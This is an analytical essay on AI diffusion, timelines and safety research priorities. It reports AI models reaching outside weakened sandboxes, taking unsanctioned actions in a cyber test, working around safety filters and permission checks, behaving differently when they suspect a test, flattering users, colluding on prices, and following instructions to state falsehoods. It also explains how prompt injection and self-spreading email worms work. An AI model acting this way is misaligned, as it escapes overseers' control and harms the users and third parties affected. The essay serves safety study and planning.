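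AI development is already partly automated. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a claim by Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. The company's Dario Amodei replied that this was ordinary business. The meaning of "leads" is unclear, but the feedback loop that Stix and colleagues describe seems to have started in a weak form, with people still in charge of most of the work.

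It is hard to tell from outside AI companies how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying the evidence could help other developers. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that nobody can confidently put an upper limit on the risk of losing control of AI, even over a period of months, because AI that improves itself might suddenly become able to topple states. The spread of AI assistants is much easier to follow. The Census Bureau surveys firms about AI every two weeks, but there is no comparable public data series on how close the most capable models are to being dangerous.

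### The argument that slow diffusion delays danger

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't accept that capability by itself makes AI dangerous. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish intelligence from power, by which they mean the ability to change one's environment. A model that could run an electricity grid has no power over the grid until a utility connects it. If power comes from deployment and deployment is slow, danger should be slow to arrive too. The argument has three premises:

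1. AI can do harm only through the access it has.
2. People and organizations control that access, and they extend it slowly where mistakes are costly.
3. A system that would misuse a lot of power will fail tests while it has only a little.

The first premise is close to true by definition, since a model with no network connection, whose output nobody reads, can't hurt anyone. But one model with one connection may have enough access to do serious harm, even if it has few users.

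The second premise describes hospitals and banks well but fits AI developers badly, since they can give their own models broad access in an afternoon and gain a lot by doing so. It also leaves out access that nobody meant to give, as in the four Claude incidents. A very capable model might also persuade people to give it access. Alexander thinks superhuman persuasion is the easiest way for AI to escape human control, and that it could arrive before either wide diffusion or full superintelligence.

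The third premise is convincing for clumsy systems. If an agent takes every instruction too literally, its owner will notice long before anyone puts it in charge of a factory. The premise fails for a model that behaves well only under observation. Anthropic's risk assessment lists as a limitation that its models may recognize tests more often than the company believes. However, the scheming that Stix and colleagues could cite in 2025 was incompetent and took place in controlled experiments. The premise is therefore neither proven nor refuted.

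An AI system might gain much power without wide deployment. The earlier estimates of OpenAI's chips and of how many busy agents each chip can support imply that the company could run about 15 million agents if it stopped all its other work. That figure could easily be wrong by a factor of ten, but even 1.5 million agents would be an enormous workforce for a company with no customers. Stix and colleagues imagine a similar jump, from hundreds of researchers to the equivalent of tens of millions.

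Such a workforce could write software, search for security flaws and design molecules, but it couldn't build a factory or run a laboratory without help from outside people or machines. Alexander suspects that the pace of technology is limited because people have to tinker with each generation before they can invent the next. So a system without wide deployment could plausibly gain a lot of power over computers, but controlling an economy would be much harder. A destructive act such as a cyberattack or the release of an engineered pathogen needs far fewer outside resources than running a country does.

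Slow adoption by firms could also delay dangerous AI, because developers rely partly on customers' payments to buy chips and would have less to spend on stronger models. Investors could make up the difference for a few years, but probably not for decades at the present rate of spending.

The main disagreement is about whether superintelligence is possible. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to the essay, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor leave superintelligent AI out of their account of how people keep control of AI, because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent. Anyone who finds Alexander's superhuman gap plausible already rejects that view. For AI of roughly human ability, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is persuasive for most organizations but weak for the few companies that build frontier models.

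### Alexander's point of no return

Alexander takes a position between these views. He defines the point of no return as the moment after which people would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that tried to eliminate humanity. By then, AI might be able to kill everyone immediately, or it might control so much of the government and economy that people could no longer coordinate to change course.

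He thinks this probably requires either superhuman AI with wide diffusion or a much stronger AI with some unknown amount of diffusion. The stronger AI could produce a century of technological progress in a year if it were given control of laboratories and factories. He gives a 25% chance that the point of no return comes within 3 years of AGI, 50% within 10 and 75% within 50, and says these numbers are a rough attempt to combine his other estimates.

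The first two figures match those for his diffusion gap, so under the assumptions used for the table above, the point of no return is as likely to come before AI does half of knowledge work as after. In the scenario he considers most likely, the two nearly coincide, and the point of no return falls around the late 2030s or early 2040s.

If he is right, slow diffusion gives people more time to avoid the worst outcome. It gives less protection against catastrophes that humanity could survive, such as an engineered epidemic, and it may remove some useful warnings. Alexander puts a 50% chance on a "warning shot" before the point of no return, meaning an AI disaster or near-disaster that frightens people as much as the September 11 attacks or the start of the COVID pandemic did. An erratic AI can cause one only if it controls something important. If organizations keep AI away from important systems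 until a laboratory has built a superintelligence, these early accidents may never happen, and the superintelligence would avoid revealing itself too soon.

### Which risks need mass use

The table sorts the main risks by how many people or organizations have to use AI before each one can occur.

| Risk | Use required | Effect of slower diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| A scheming model takes over its developer's systems | Internal use only | Small, mostly through lower revenue |
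| A few insiders use a model to seize power | Internal use only | Could make it worse, because nobody else has comparable AI |
| A model breaks into outside systems during testing | One model with a connection | Small |
| Someone makes a biological weapon with AI's help | One malicious user with a capable, poorly guarded model | Fewer potential attackers |
| People depend on AI so much that they can't take back control | Much of the economy and government | Delays it |
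| One fault affects millions of assistants at once | Millions of users | Delays it |

Biological weapons are the hardest case in which to judge whether the danger depends on widespread use. One user is enough to cause harm, but each new user slightly raises the chance that someone tries. Restricting a model to a smaller group helps only if the safeguards also work for that group. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's filters against bioweapon assistance did not run on 133 million chats by contractors over the 11 months to April 2026.

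The ten-year estimate gives researchers a rough deadline for the last two risks, though dependence may come years after adoption. It gives them almost no information about the first three. Someone who studies deception in models could still estimate how likely superhuman AI is to exist by the time assistants are widespread. Combining Alexander's odds for AGI with those for the superhuman gap, and again assuming independence and an even spread, gives about a one-in-seven chance by 2030, one in three by 2036 and a little over one in two by 2046. Assistants will therefore probably become widespread before superhuman AI arrives if they reach most people in 2036, but probably not if they take until 2046.

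A one-in-seven chance by 2030 is high enough that work on deception shouldn't wait for adoption figures. Sarma and colleagues recommend basing safety measures on developments in AI capability, and jobs policy on observed changes in the labor market. They suggest that planners should reconsider any assumption of long timelines if AI completes software projects of several weeks on its own or substantially automates more than half of AI research.

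The first event has arguably happened. METR (2026) noted in a June progress report that agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the source code, which would take people weeks. Rebuilding an existing program is easier to check than most projects, so planners could reasonably ask for a second example. The second event probably hasn't happened, if Calvin's figure of 26% is roughly right.

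## Safety problems that grow with the number of users

An assistant too weak to cause a catastrophe can still do a lot of harm once hundreds of millions of people use it. Rare errors add up, one attack can reach more victims, and one company's decisions affect more people. Flattery, overreliance and occasional serious mistakes are already problems, even though at most about one American adult in twenty has a working agent. Attacks that spread from agent to agent would require more people to use agents, and a general loss of human influence would require people to delegate far more to AI than they do now.

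### Ten thousand harmful errors a day

Suppose 100 million people each give an assistant ten tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 ends in a harmful error, such as a payment to the wrong person. The number of harmful errors each day is

100,000,000 × 10 × 1/100,000 = 10,000

or about 3.7 million a year. Yet the average user would go 27 years between such errors, so nearly everyone would consider the assistant extremely reliable.

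As more people use assistants, the total number of harmful errors rises even though the risk to each user doesn't, and banks, courts and support staff have more errors to correct. Muse had roughly 2.5 million daily users in October. If each gave it ten tasks a day and one task in 100,000 went harmfully wrong, they would suffer 250 harmful errors a day. To keep the total at 250 with 100 million users, Meta would have to cut the error rate to one in 4 million.

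Ordinary testing can't confirm very low rates of harmful error. If an assistant completes n test tasks without a harmful error, a developer can be 95% confident that its harmful error rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in 100,000 would take 300,000 clean test tasks. A test of 1,800 clean tasks would show only that the rate is below one in 600, which would still allow up to 1.7 million harmful errors a day if assistants did a billion tasks a day. The test tasks would also have to resemble what people ask assistants to do.

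Chatbots already have this problem. *Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) describes a lawsuit in which two parents allege that ChatGPT encouraged their 16-year-old son to kill himself. Seven more lawsuits with similar allegations followed in November 2025. According to Carlini, OpenAI said that the model was safe in almost all interactions, which could be true even if every allegation is correct. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) estimates that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. If one in a million of them had a dangerous conversation in a given week, that would be at least 700 people.

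Agents can also cause accidents that, unlike bad advice, may leave the user no time to reconsider. Carlini, who works at Anthropic, gives the example of a programmer who connects a model to a company's live database without checking its work. The model gets stuck, tries to undo its changes, and deletes the database.

### What a sandbox test says about ordinary use

The calculation needs a realistic error rate, which is hard to find. Some of the best-known measurements concern sandboxes, which are isolated environments that limit the files, tools and networks an agent can reach. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios with deliberately weakened sandboxes. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 used material from outside the sandbox in 39% of them, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

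Multiplying 3.1% by a billion tasks a day would give 31 million violations, which is a meaningless number. Most tasks don't take place in a broken sandbox with something useful just outside it. A sensible estimate needs another factor:

incidents per day = tasks per day × share of tasks that offer an opportunity × rate in the test

If one task in 10,000 offered an opportunity like those in the test, a billion tasks a day would produce 3,100 daily incidents with Mythos 5.2 and 39,000 with Mythos 5. If one in a million did, the figures would be 31 and 390. The test doesn't measure how common such opportunities are, and no one has published a measurement.

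The rate also depends on what the testers count. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a separate Anthropic test that gives a model a routine software task in one of 26 weakened environments and places a credential, file or online service outside the environment that would make the task easier. Faisal reports that the newest models reached outside in 21% to 32% of more than 1,700 scenarios. In just 0.6% to 1.6%, they went on to use what they found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed.

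The rate of unsanctioned actions was high in a different setting, a test by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the model's cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

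Monitoring of real work gives a much lower figure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports that the model worked around safety filters or broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions inside the company.

| Setting | Model | What counts as a failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened sandboxes, over 1,800 scenarios | Mythos 5 | Used outside material | 39% |
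| The same test | Mythos 5.2 | Used outside material | 3.1% |
| Siren, over 1,700 scenarios | Mythos 5 | Misused outside material | 25.8% |
| Siren | Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | Reached outside | 21% to 32% |
| Siren | Mythos 5.2 and the Claude 5.5 models | Misused outside material | 0.6% to 1.6% |
| AISI hacking challenge, 43 runs | Mythos 5 | Unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations | 21% |
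| Anthropic's own internal use | Mythos 5.1 | Worked around filters or permission checks | Under 0.01% of completions |

The last row is the closest to ordinary use, but it covers only Anthropic's staff and only the cases that monitoring caught. It also counts completions, which are single outputs from the model, and an agent may need dozens of them for one task. If failures were independent and happened in exactly 0.01% of completions, about one in 200 tasks that took fifty completions would contain a failure. Most failures would probably do no harm, since Anthropic found that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

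Comparisons between models on the same test are more informative than the rates themselves. Mythos 5.2 used outside material about one-thirteenth as often as Mythos 5. This looks like progress, though some of the improvement could come from models getting better at recognizing tests. In 43% of transcripts from a separate audit of Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changes the model's behavior, or even in which direction. Until someone measures this effect, a test rate could overstate the rate in ordinary use because the scenarios are tempting, or understate it because the model behaves better when it suspects a test.

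Siren found that instructions affect how often models reach outside their sandbox, which may be its most useful result for everyday assistants. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points. Removing text that gave the model broad authority over its machine, or told it to search thoroughly, cut the rate by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models. A user who tells an agent to do whatever it takes may therefore raise the risk considerably. Naming the sandbox and listing six plain rules made the models 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside. With two further protections, misuse fell to zero in five models, although zero cases in 1,700 scenarios is still statistically compatible with a true rate of about one in 570.

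Developers also struggle to find rare failures after they happen. Anthropic's first search for unauthorized access by its models covered roughly 141,000 transcripts and missed a fourth incident because it overlooked a set of transcripts in which models had internet access. In the wider search, software checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet use, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the software flagged. At a billion tasks a day, users would generate 481 million transcripts in less than 12 hours.

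### Hostile instructions in what an agent reads

A language model receives its user's request and the contents of a web page as one stream of text. Developers train models to obey the user and treat the page as information, but this training sometimes fails. This allows prompt injection, in which someone puts text in a web page, email or calendar invitation to make the model do something its user never asked for.

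The damage depends on what the agent can reach. A chatbot that summarizes a hostile page may produce a bad summary, but an agent can act through its user's accounts. The programmer Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the dangerous combination of access to private data, exposure to outsiders' text and a way to send information out. A personal agent needs all three for ordinary jobs such as answering mail. The mailbox is especially sensitive because many services send password resets there.

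More users make an attack more profitable. Suppose a malicious text costs $50,000 to develop, works on one in every 1,000 agents that read it, and earns $100 each time it works. The attacker earns an average of 10 cents per agent and breaks even once 500,000 agents have read the text. If 100 million read it, the attacker earns $10 million. Criminals may therefore ignore agents while they are rare and start attacking them quite suddenly once they are common, even if agents have become somewhat harder to fool by then.

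An attack could also make each agent pass it on to the user's contacts. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated such a self-spreading message among email assistants in a laboratory, in *Here Comes The AI Worm*. Epidemiologists would describe its spread with a reproduction number,

R = c × a × s

where c is the number of people each compromised agent writes to, a is the share of them with a similar agent and s is the chance that the attack works. With 100 contacts and a 10% success rate, R is at most 0.5 if one person in twenty has an agent, so the attack dies out. If half of people have one, R is 5, and the tenth round of messages would compromise nearly 10 million agents if nobody intervened. In this example the danger begins when adoption passes 10%.

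*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports on a public competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts to fool 22 AI agents. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, or about one in 30. An attacker can keep trying, and if each attempt had an independent one-in-30 chance, at least one of 20 attempts would succeed about half the time.

Models have improved since then. The Mythos 5.1 system card, published in September 2026, describes the model as Anthropic's most robust so far on an outside benchmark of prompt injection, but this ranking doesn't show how often attacks still succeed. Even if attacks now worked a hundred times less often than in the competition, an attack that reached 100 million agents would still succeed against about 33,000 of them.

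The vulnerability has already appeared in widely sold products. In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that could have let an attacker extract a company's data by sending a single email, without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed it and said no customers had been affected. Muse disclosed its user's location without being attacked, which suggests that agents can reveal private information to an outsider who simply talks to them. Targeted attacks are therefore a risk at today's level of adoption, though self-spreading attacks probably need several times as many agents.

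### Whose interests the assistant serves

In 2024 Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, published *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a long study of assistants that plan and act for their users. They argue that an assistant's behavior involves the AI system, the user, the developer and society, and that the assistant is misaligned if it unduly favors one of them at the expense of another. Obeying the user is therefore not enough. For example, an agent that books tables at five restaurants and cancels four at the last minute helps its user at the expense of the restaurants and other diners.

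Much of the study had to be prediction, because few people had such an agent in 2024. Better evidence is now available on some of the conflicts it describes.

**Flattery.** Training rewards a model for replies that people like, and people like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that was meant to make it more personable, but the model praised almost anything users wrote. Many users presumably enjoyed this at first. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

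Flattery is more dangerous from an agent, because the agent can act on the plan it has praised. Someone who wants to put their savings into a friend's restaurant needs to hear about the risks before the agent transfers the money. In Rainie and Anderson's May poll, 29% of language model users said a model had played a role in a major financial decision, and 49% said one had helped them manage a medical condition.

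**Manipulation.** In the same poll, 22% of the 1,163 users said they had felt manipulated by a chatbot. If this holds for everyone who used one that week, about 14% of American adults, or nearly 40 million people, have felt manipulated. The figure is hard to interpret because successful manipulation often goes unnoticed, and people who notice it may well resist it. People may also call a reply manipulative when it was only flattering or wrong. Still, Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI-generated content can be as effective at influencing people as human writing.

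**Developers and the businesses that deploy models.** A company that builds a product on a model gives it standing instructions, called a system prompt, which users usually can't see. According to the system card, Mythos 5.1 followed system prompts that told it to assert something it knew to be false more often than other recent Claude models did, when it judged the harm to be low. A shop could want its sales assistant to follow such instructions.

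A developer can influence far more people than a shop can. Carlini points out that in 2025, when users asked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, about Israel and Palestine, it would search for Musk's views and repeat them. The company said this was unintended and that it had fixed the problem, but one person's opinion had still shaped the answers that every user received on the subject. With ten times as many users, the same fault would reach ten times as many people.

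**Advertisers.** If Muse stays free for most users, somebody else will have to pay for it. OpenAI said in January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT, labeled and separate from the answers. An agent that shops for its user creates a subtler conflict of interest, because a seller could pay a commission to be chosen. If this made the average purchase $2 worse for the user, hardly anyone would notice, but 100 million users making 50 purchases a year each would lose a total of $10 billion a year.

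Flattery is plainly present at today's level of adoption. There is good reason to suspect that personal agents also favor sellers who pay the company behind the agent, though good evidence is still lacking. Competition should discourage this, since a company caught doing it would lose trust, but users can't easily catch it because they rarely see the hotels their agent passed over.

### Assistants that deal with one another

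So far most agents deal with people, websites and ordinary software. If 5% of people have an agent and two random people arrange something, the chance that both have one is 0.25%. At 50% adoption, it is 25%. So a tenfold rise in users brings a hundredfold rise in dealings between agents. Businesses may make these dealings common sooner by using their own agents to answer customers.

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the possible failures by what the agents are trying to achieve.

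- In miscoordination, agents have compatible goals but fail to work together. Thousands of agents looking for the quietest clinic all book the same one, which is then the busiest.
- In conflict, their goals clash and the result is bad for everyone. Each agent reserves several apartment viewings to be safe, so no viewings are left for people who would have turned up.
- In collusion, agents cooperate when they shouldn't, usually at a third party's expense.

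Collusion has the clearest experimental support. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had language models set prices in a simulated market. The models quickly settled on prices above the competitive level without being told to collude. Real markets have more sellers and more ways to undercut a rival, and a buyer's agent can compare hundreds of offers, so agents could raise or lower prices overall.

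Testing one agent at a time would miss all three kinds of failure, because each agent can do exactly what its user wants and still contribute to a bad result. An early example occurred in the stock market on May 6, 2010, when automated trading helped cut the value of American shares by hundreds of billions of dollars within minutes, before most of the loss reversed. Consumer agents are still too rare to cause anything similar in everyday markets.

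### When errors coincide

A more immediate problem is that a few models serve most people, so the same error can affect millions of users on the same day. In the May poll, 43% of American adults had used ChatGPT in the past week and 38% had used Gemini, while no other chatbot reached 20%.

In the earlier example, each of the 100 million users has a one-in-10,000 chance of a harmful error on any given day. If the errors are independent, the total will be between 9,800 and 10,200 on most days. Now suppose the errors all come from a single fault that affects every user at once, with a one-in-10,000 chance each day. Then on almost every day nobody suffers an error, but about once in 27 years all 100 million users do. Both cases average 10,000 errors a day, but a bank that can refund 10,000 customers a day indefinitely can't refund 100 million at once.

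Real errors fall between these extremes, and even a small correlation has a large effect. With N users, an error probability of p and a correlation of ρ between any two users' errors, the standard deviation of the daily total is

√( N · p · (1 − p) · [1 + (N − 1) · ρ] )

This is 100 when the correlation ρ is zero, but 100,000 when ρ is only 0.01, which is ten times the average number of errors. The term with ρ is multiplied by the number of users, so correlation matters more as adoption grows.

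Switching between developers helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models learn from similar data by similar methods, which probably explains much of this. In the May poll, 46% of users said they compare answers from several models. This is sensible, but agreement between two models is weaker evidence than agreement between two people who reached their conclusions separately.

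AI assistants have already made the same error for many users at once. Over a single weekend, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's behavior for a huge number of users, and the new version flattered them. The damage was limited partly because ChatGPT mostly just answered questions at the time. A similar fault in an agent could cancel appointments or send money on behalf of everyone who used it, and the harm would grow with the number of accounts people had connected.

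### Dependence and the loss of human influence

In the May poll, 39% of users said they were growing too dependent on language models for answers instead of thinking for themselves, and 51% said they at least sometimes felt lazy when using them. Yet 42% thought AI had improved their critical thinking, and only 8% thought it had made it worse. So at least 31% of users felt too dependent but did not think AI had worsened their critical thinking. Two-thirds said they check AI's answers against other sources.

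People may be poor judges of their own skills, so measurements are more useful. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterward. The study was observational, so other changes at the clinics may explain some of the drop, but it still suggests that skilled people can lose ability within months of starting to rely on AI.

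Whole organizations can lose skills in the same way. If every accountant at a firm has forgotten how to close the books by hand, the firm can't switch the agent off, even if it has good reason to.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) take this concern much further in *Gradual Disempowerment*. They argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI system seizing power. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

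1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they need people, as workers, taxpayers, soldiers, officials and audiences.
2. As AI becomes cheaper and better in these roles, competition pushes organizations to replace people with it.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to serve them.
4. Losses in one area make losses in others more likely. For example, people with less economic power have less political influence, and so less chance of changing the rules of the economy.

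Every choice along the way could make sense to the person making it. A company that keeps human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a minister who ignores an AI adviser gets worse results than a rival who listens to it. Perhaps no single decision would be alarming enough to provoke resistance.

The most doubtful premise is that institutions serve people because they need people's work. Pensioners mostly don't work, but democratic governments give them a great deal of attention because they vote. Ownership and legal rights could protect everyone else in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues would reply that those rights currently depend on institutions staffed by people, who can refuse to carry out orders. A vote protects a pensioner less if the police, courts and civil service would work just as well without human cooperation.

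Personal assistants could strengthen or weaken people's influence. A loyal assistant might explain a planning proposal to a tenant and help her object in time. But someone who lets an assistant choose their news, investments and candidates keeps the formal power to decide but may stop using it. The outcome depends heavily on whose interests the assistant serves, which is one reason flattery and commercial steering matter beyond their immediate harms.

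Personal dependence on AI is already common, but gradual disempowerment is a long way off, if it happens at all. AI assists about 6% of American work hours, and people still make nearly all the important decisions in companies and governments. Gradual disempowerment would probably require much deeper delegation, in both public and private institutions, than the ladder's highest threshold of a quarter of people's computer work.

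### Does wide use also make people safer?

Wide use can also spread protection. Mozilla's Brian Grinstead said the company had spent the year hardening its Firefox browser with successive Claude models, and that each round left fewer and subtler bugs to find (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). These fixes protect everyone who uses Firefox, including people who never use AI. But Grinstead also said Mythos 5.2 roughly doubled its predecessor's results in finding vulnerabilities. The earlier rounds had evidently left many bugs for a stronger model to find, and attackers may eventually have such a model too.

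Fixes can spread faster when a few companies run most of the agents. In the example of a self-spreading attack with an R of 5, blocking it on 80% of agents brings R down to 1, so it stops growing. If a handful of companies run nearly all the agents, they could do this in a day. Relying on a small number of models makes errors coincide, but it also lets one correction reach almost everyone. People who run open-weight assistants on their own machines would have to install the fix themselves, and many would be slow to do it.

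Wide use also exposes faults early. A thousand testers who each give an agent ten tasks a day would meet a one-in-100,000 error about every ten days, but a one-in-a-billion error only about every 270 years. With 100 million users giving tasks at the same rate, the rarer error would turn up about once a day. It is better to discover it while agents book restaurants than after they run payrolls. For example, OpenAI quickly withdrew a flattering version of GPT-4o after public complaints exposed the fault, which its own testing had failed to stop.

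Relying on early use to reveal faults works only if somebody notices them and the developer can correct them before they do much harm. A user will report a missing payment, but not a slightly worse hotel or a gradual loss of skill. Early use also doesn't reveal faults that appear only when half the population has an agent, such as an attack that can't spread at 5% adoption.

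## How to divide safety research over the years available

Safety researchers don't know whether they have three years or ten. Work that could help within three years deserves more effort than the probability of that timeline alone suggests, because fewer people will have had time to do it by then. The main exceptions are projects that let the field do much more work later, such as training researchers.

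### What to start early and what to leave

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the philosopher Toby Ord gave one reason for delaying work on existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or long-term future) and several for starting early. He expected most of the risk from AI to be at least 25 to 35 years away.

His reason for waiting is nearsightedness. Someone who spends ten years making one kind of AI safer may discover that developers have built a different kind, or that they would have fixed the problem without her. Ord thought that specific research could quite plausibly be worth less than a tenth as much now as later. Four effects favor starting early:

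- Course setting: a field that is heading the wrong way wastes less effort if somebody notices soon.
- Self-improvement: a new skill or a better-run organization pays off over more years.
- Growth: an hour spent recruiting people early on could produce a hundred hours of work later.
- Serial depth: some research proceeds in stages that each need the results of the last, so adding people can't shorten it much.

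Ord therefore advised choosing a direction and building up the field, and leaving most specialist research until the danger was closer. Twelve of his 25 to 35 years have passed, so the same reasoning supports much more specialist research today than in 2014.

### Why a near deadline deserves extra weight

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, considers what changes when nobody knows the deadline. Only people working now can prepare for an early deadline, whereas many people, including some still at school, will be able to prepare for a late one.

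The size of this effect depends on how quickly the returns to extra work diminish. Suppose nobody knows how hard a problem is. It might take 1,000 person-years of work, or a million, or anything in between, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that researchers solve it with x person-years is then

P(x) = log₁₀(x / 1,000) / 3

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 person-years raises the chance by 33 percentage points, and so does going from 10,000 to 100,000, which takes ten times as much work. After x person-years, the value of one more is therefore proportional to 1/x, or to p/x if the deadline has probability p.

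In the example below, the field has a 30% chance of facing a three-year deadline and a 70% chance of facing a ten-year one.

| Deadline | Probability (p) | Person-years done by then (x) | Chance of solving the problem | p/x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three years | 30% | 3,000 | 16% | 0.000100 |
| Ten years | 70% | 20,000 | 43% | 0.000035 |

An extra person-year aimed at the three-year deadline is worth 2.9 times as much, even though that deadline is less than half as likely.

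The same rule applies to the whole field's time. Suppose the two deadlines need entirely different work, and that everything done after the third year goes to the later one. The best division gives each deadline a share of the 20,000 person-years equal to its probability, so the early deadline, at 30%, would get 6,000. But the field can do only 3,000 in the first three years, so all of them should go to the early deadline. Even with a 10% chance, that deadline should get 2,000 of the first 3,000.

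This answer is too extreme to follow literally, because a lot of safety work would help with either deadline. It also depends heavily on the assumption of logarithmic returns. If the chance of success grew with the square root of effort instead, the early deadline's advantage would shrink from 2.9 times to 1.1 times.

Cotton-Barratt's own comparison includes a term for nearsightedness:

v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

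Researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research group, gave estimates comparing two scenarios. In the early one, human-level AI arrives within 20 years of 2015, and in the late one it arrives in the 50 years after that. Their median estimates were that the early scenario was 0.22 times as likely as the late one, that work done today would be 1.5 times as relevant to it, and that the total effort before AI arrived would be 10 times as large in the late scenario. Multiplying the three ratios gives 3.3, so extra work on early AI came out about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI.

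Only five to eight people answered each question, and they disagreed widely. Combining the most extreme answers gives a range from 0.12 to 153. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, a later quantitative analysis from the Center on Long-Term Risk, also concludes that funders should probably spend more now.

### Why growth favors the later deadline

The calculation so far assumes that work done today doesn't affect how much work other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that effort on each problem grows exponentially, in proportion to the work already done. Anything that adds 1% to the total now then still adds 1% when the deadline arrives. With logarithmic returns, a 1% increase is worth the same whether the total is 3,000 person-years or 20,000, so work aimed at the early deadline no longer has an advantage.

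The choice then depends on how likely each deadline is and how much work people have already done on each problem. With his respondents' median answers, work on later AI becomes about one and a half times as valuable as work on early AI. He expected the true figure to lie between the two results.

The field in the example does 840 person-years of work in its first year and grows by 18% a year, so it will do about 3,000 in three years and 20,000 in ten. If faster recruitment doubles the growth rate to 36%, the three-year total rises only to about 3,500, while the ten-year total rises to 48,000. At the odds above, more than nine-tenths of the expected benefit of faster recruitment comes from the ten-year deadline.

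### Planning for ten years or for three

In a 2022 online discussion, one writer argued that most of the field could safely invest in infrastructure, movement building and projects lasting 10 to 20 years, while a few researchers took a chance on work that might produce results sooner. One reason was that if human-level AI cost a billion dollars to build, companies would be less likely to pay for it unless weaker models had already made money. Weaker models have since made a great deal of money, so this reason now favors shorter plans. A critic replied at the time that one plausible story in which things go well is a poor reason to tell people not to prepare for other outcomes.

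A forum post from early 2025 argued almost the opposite. It concluded that many AI governance plans and some technical ones were obsolete because of shorter forecasts, a new kind of reasoning model, cheap Chinese models and a new American administration. It advised people to heavily discount any plan that needed several years. It suggested that even a 30% chance of having less than four years could be enough to make that case a top priority.

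In *Broad Timelines* (March 2026), Ord argued against choosing between short and long timelines. His median date for transformative AI, roughly AI that could take over the world if misaligned, is 2038, but his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He gives about a one-in-five chance that it arrives within 5 years, so a book that takes 5 years to have an effect keeps about 80% of its expected value. He guesses that someone whose best option takes 5 to 10 years to produce results should still choose it about half the time.

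Ord thinks governments and academics do too little to prepare for early arrival, while people already working on AI safety may neglect slow projects. He adds that plans for late arrival shouldn't depend on today's circumstances, because by 2035 different companies may lead the industry and their models may work differently.

Ord's 80% figure makes slow projects look better than the worked example does, because it counts only the chance of finishing too late. In the example, a person-year that produces something useful within three years is in time for either deadline and has a value of 0.000135, compared with 0.000035 if the result arrives in year five. The slower project has to be nearly four times as productive to compensate. Ord acknowledges that the present neglect of safety work also matters, and says it can matter more than the risk of being late.

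### How much work is left

*How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, an essay from April 2026, tries to estimate how much work it will take to make AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend. It uses a scale from Chris Olah of Anthropic that runs from "trivial" to "impossible", with the steam engine, the Apollo program and P versus NP, a problem in theoretical computer science, in between.

| Problem | Person-years of work | Period |
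|---|---|---|
| Making steam engines safe | 15,000 to 30,000 | About 200 years |
| Apollo and the rocketry that led to it | 3.3 to 3.7 million | 69 years |
| AI safety and alignment so far | 3,600 to 27,000 | 25 years |

The essay guesses that alignment is 10% to 20% done, and that it is harder than steam-engine safety but probably easier than the Apollo program. These numbers are very rough. Language models produced most of the person-year estimates, which varied widely from model to model.

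If 10,000 person-years of work have been done so far, which is the essay's central figure, the whole job would take 50,000 to 100,000. Another 20,000 over the next ten years would make it 30% to 60% complete. The faster-growing field in the earlier example would reach 58,000, which is enough only if the problem is at the easy end of that range. The essay also concludes that the field is very unlikely to finish in time. It proposes more than doubling the field's growth rate and, if possible, gaining extra time.

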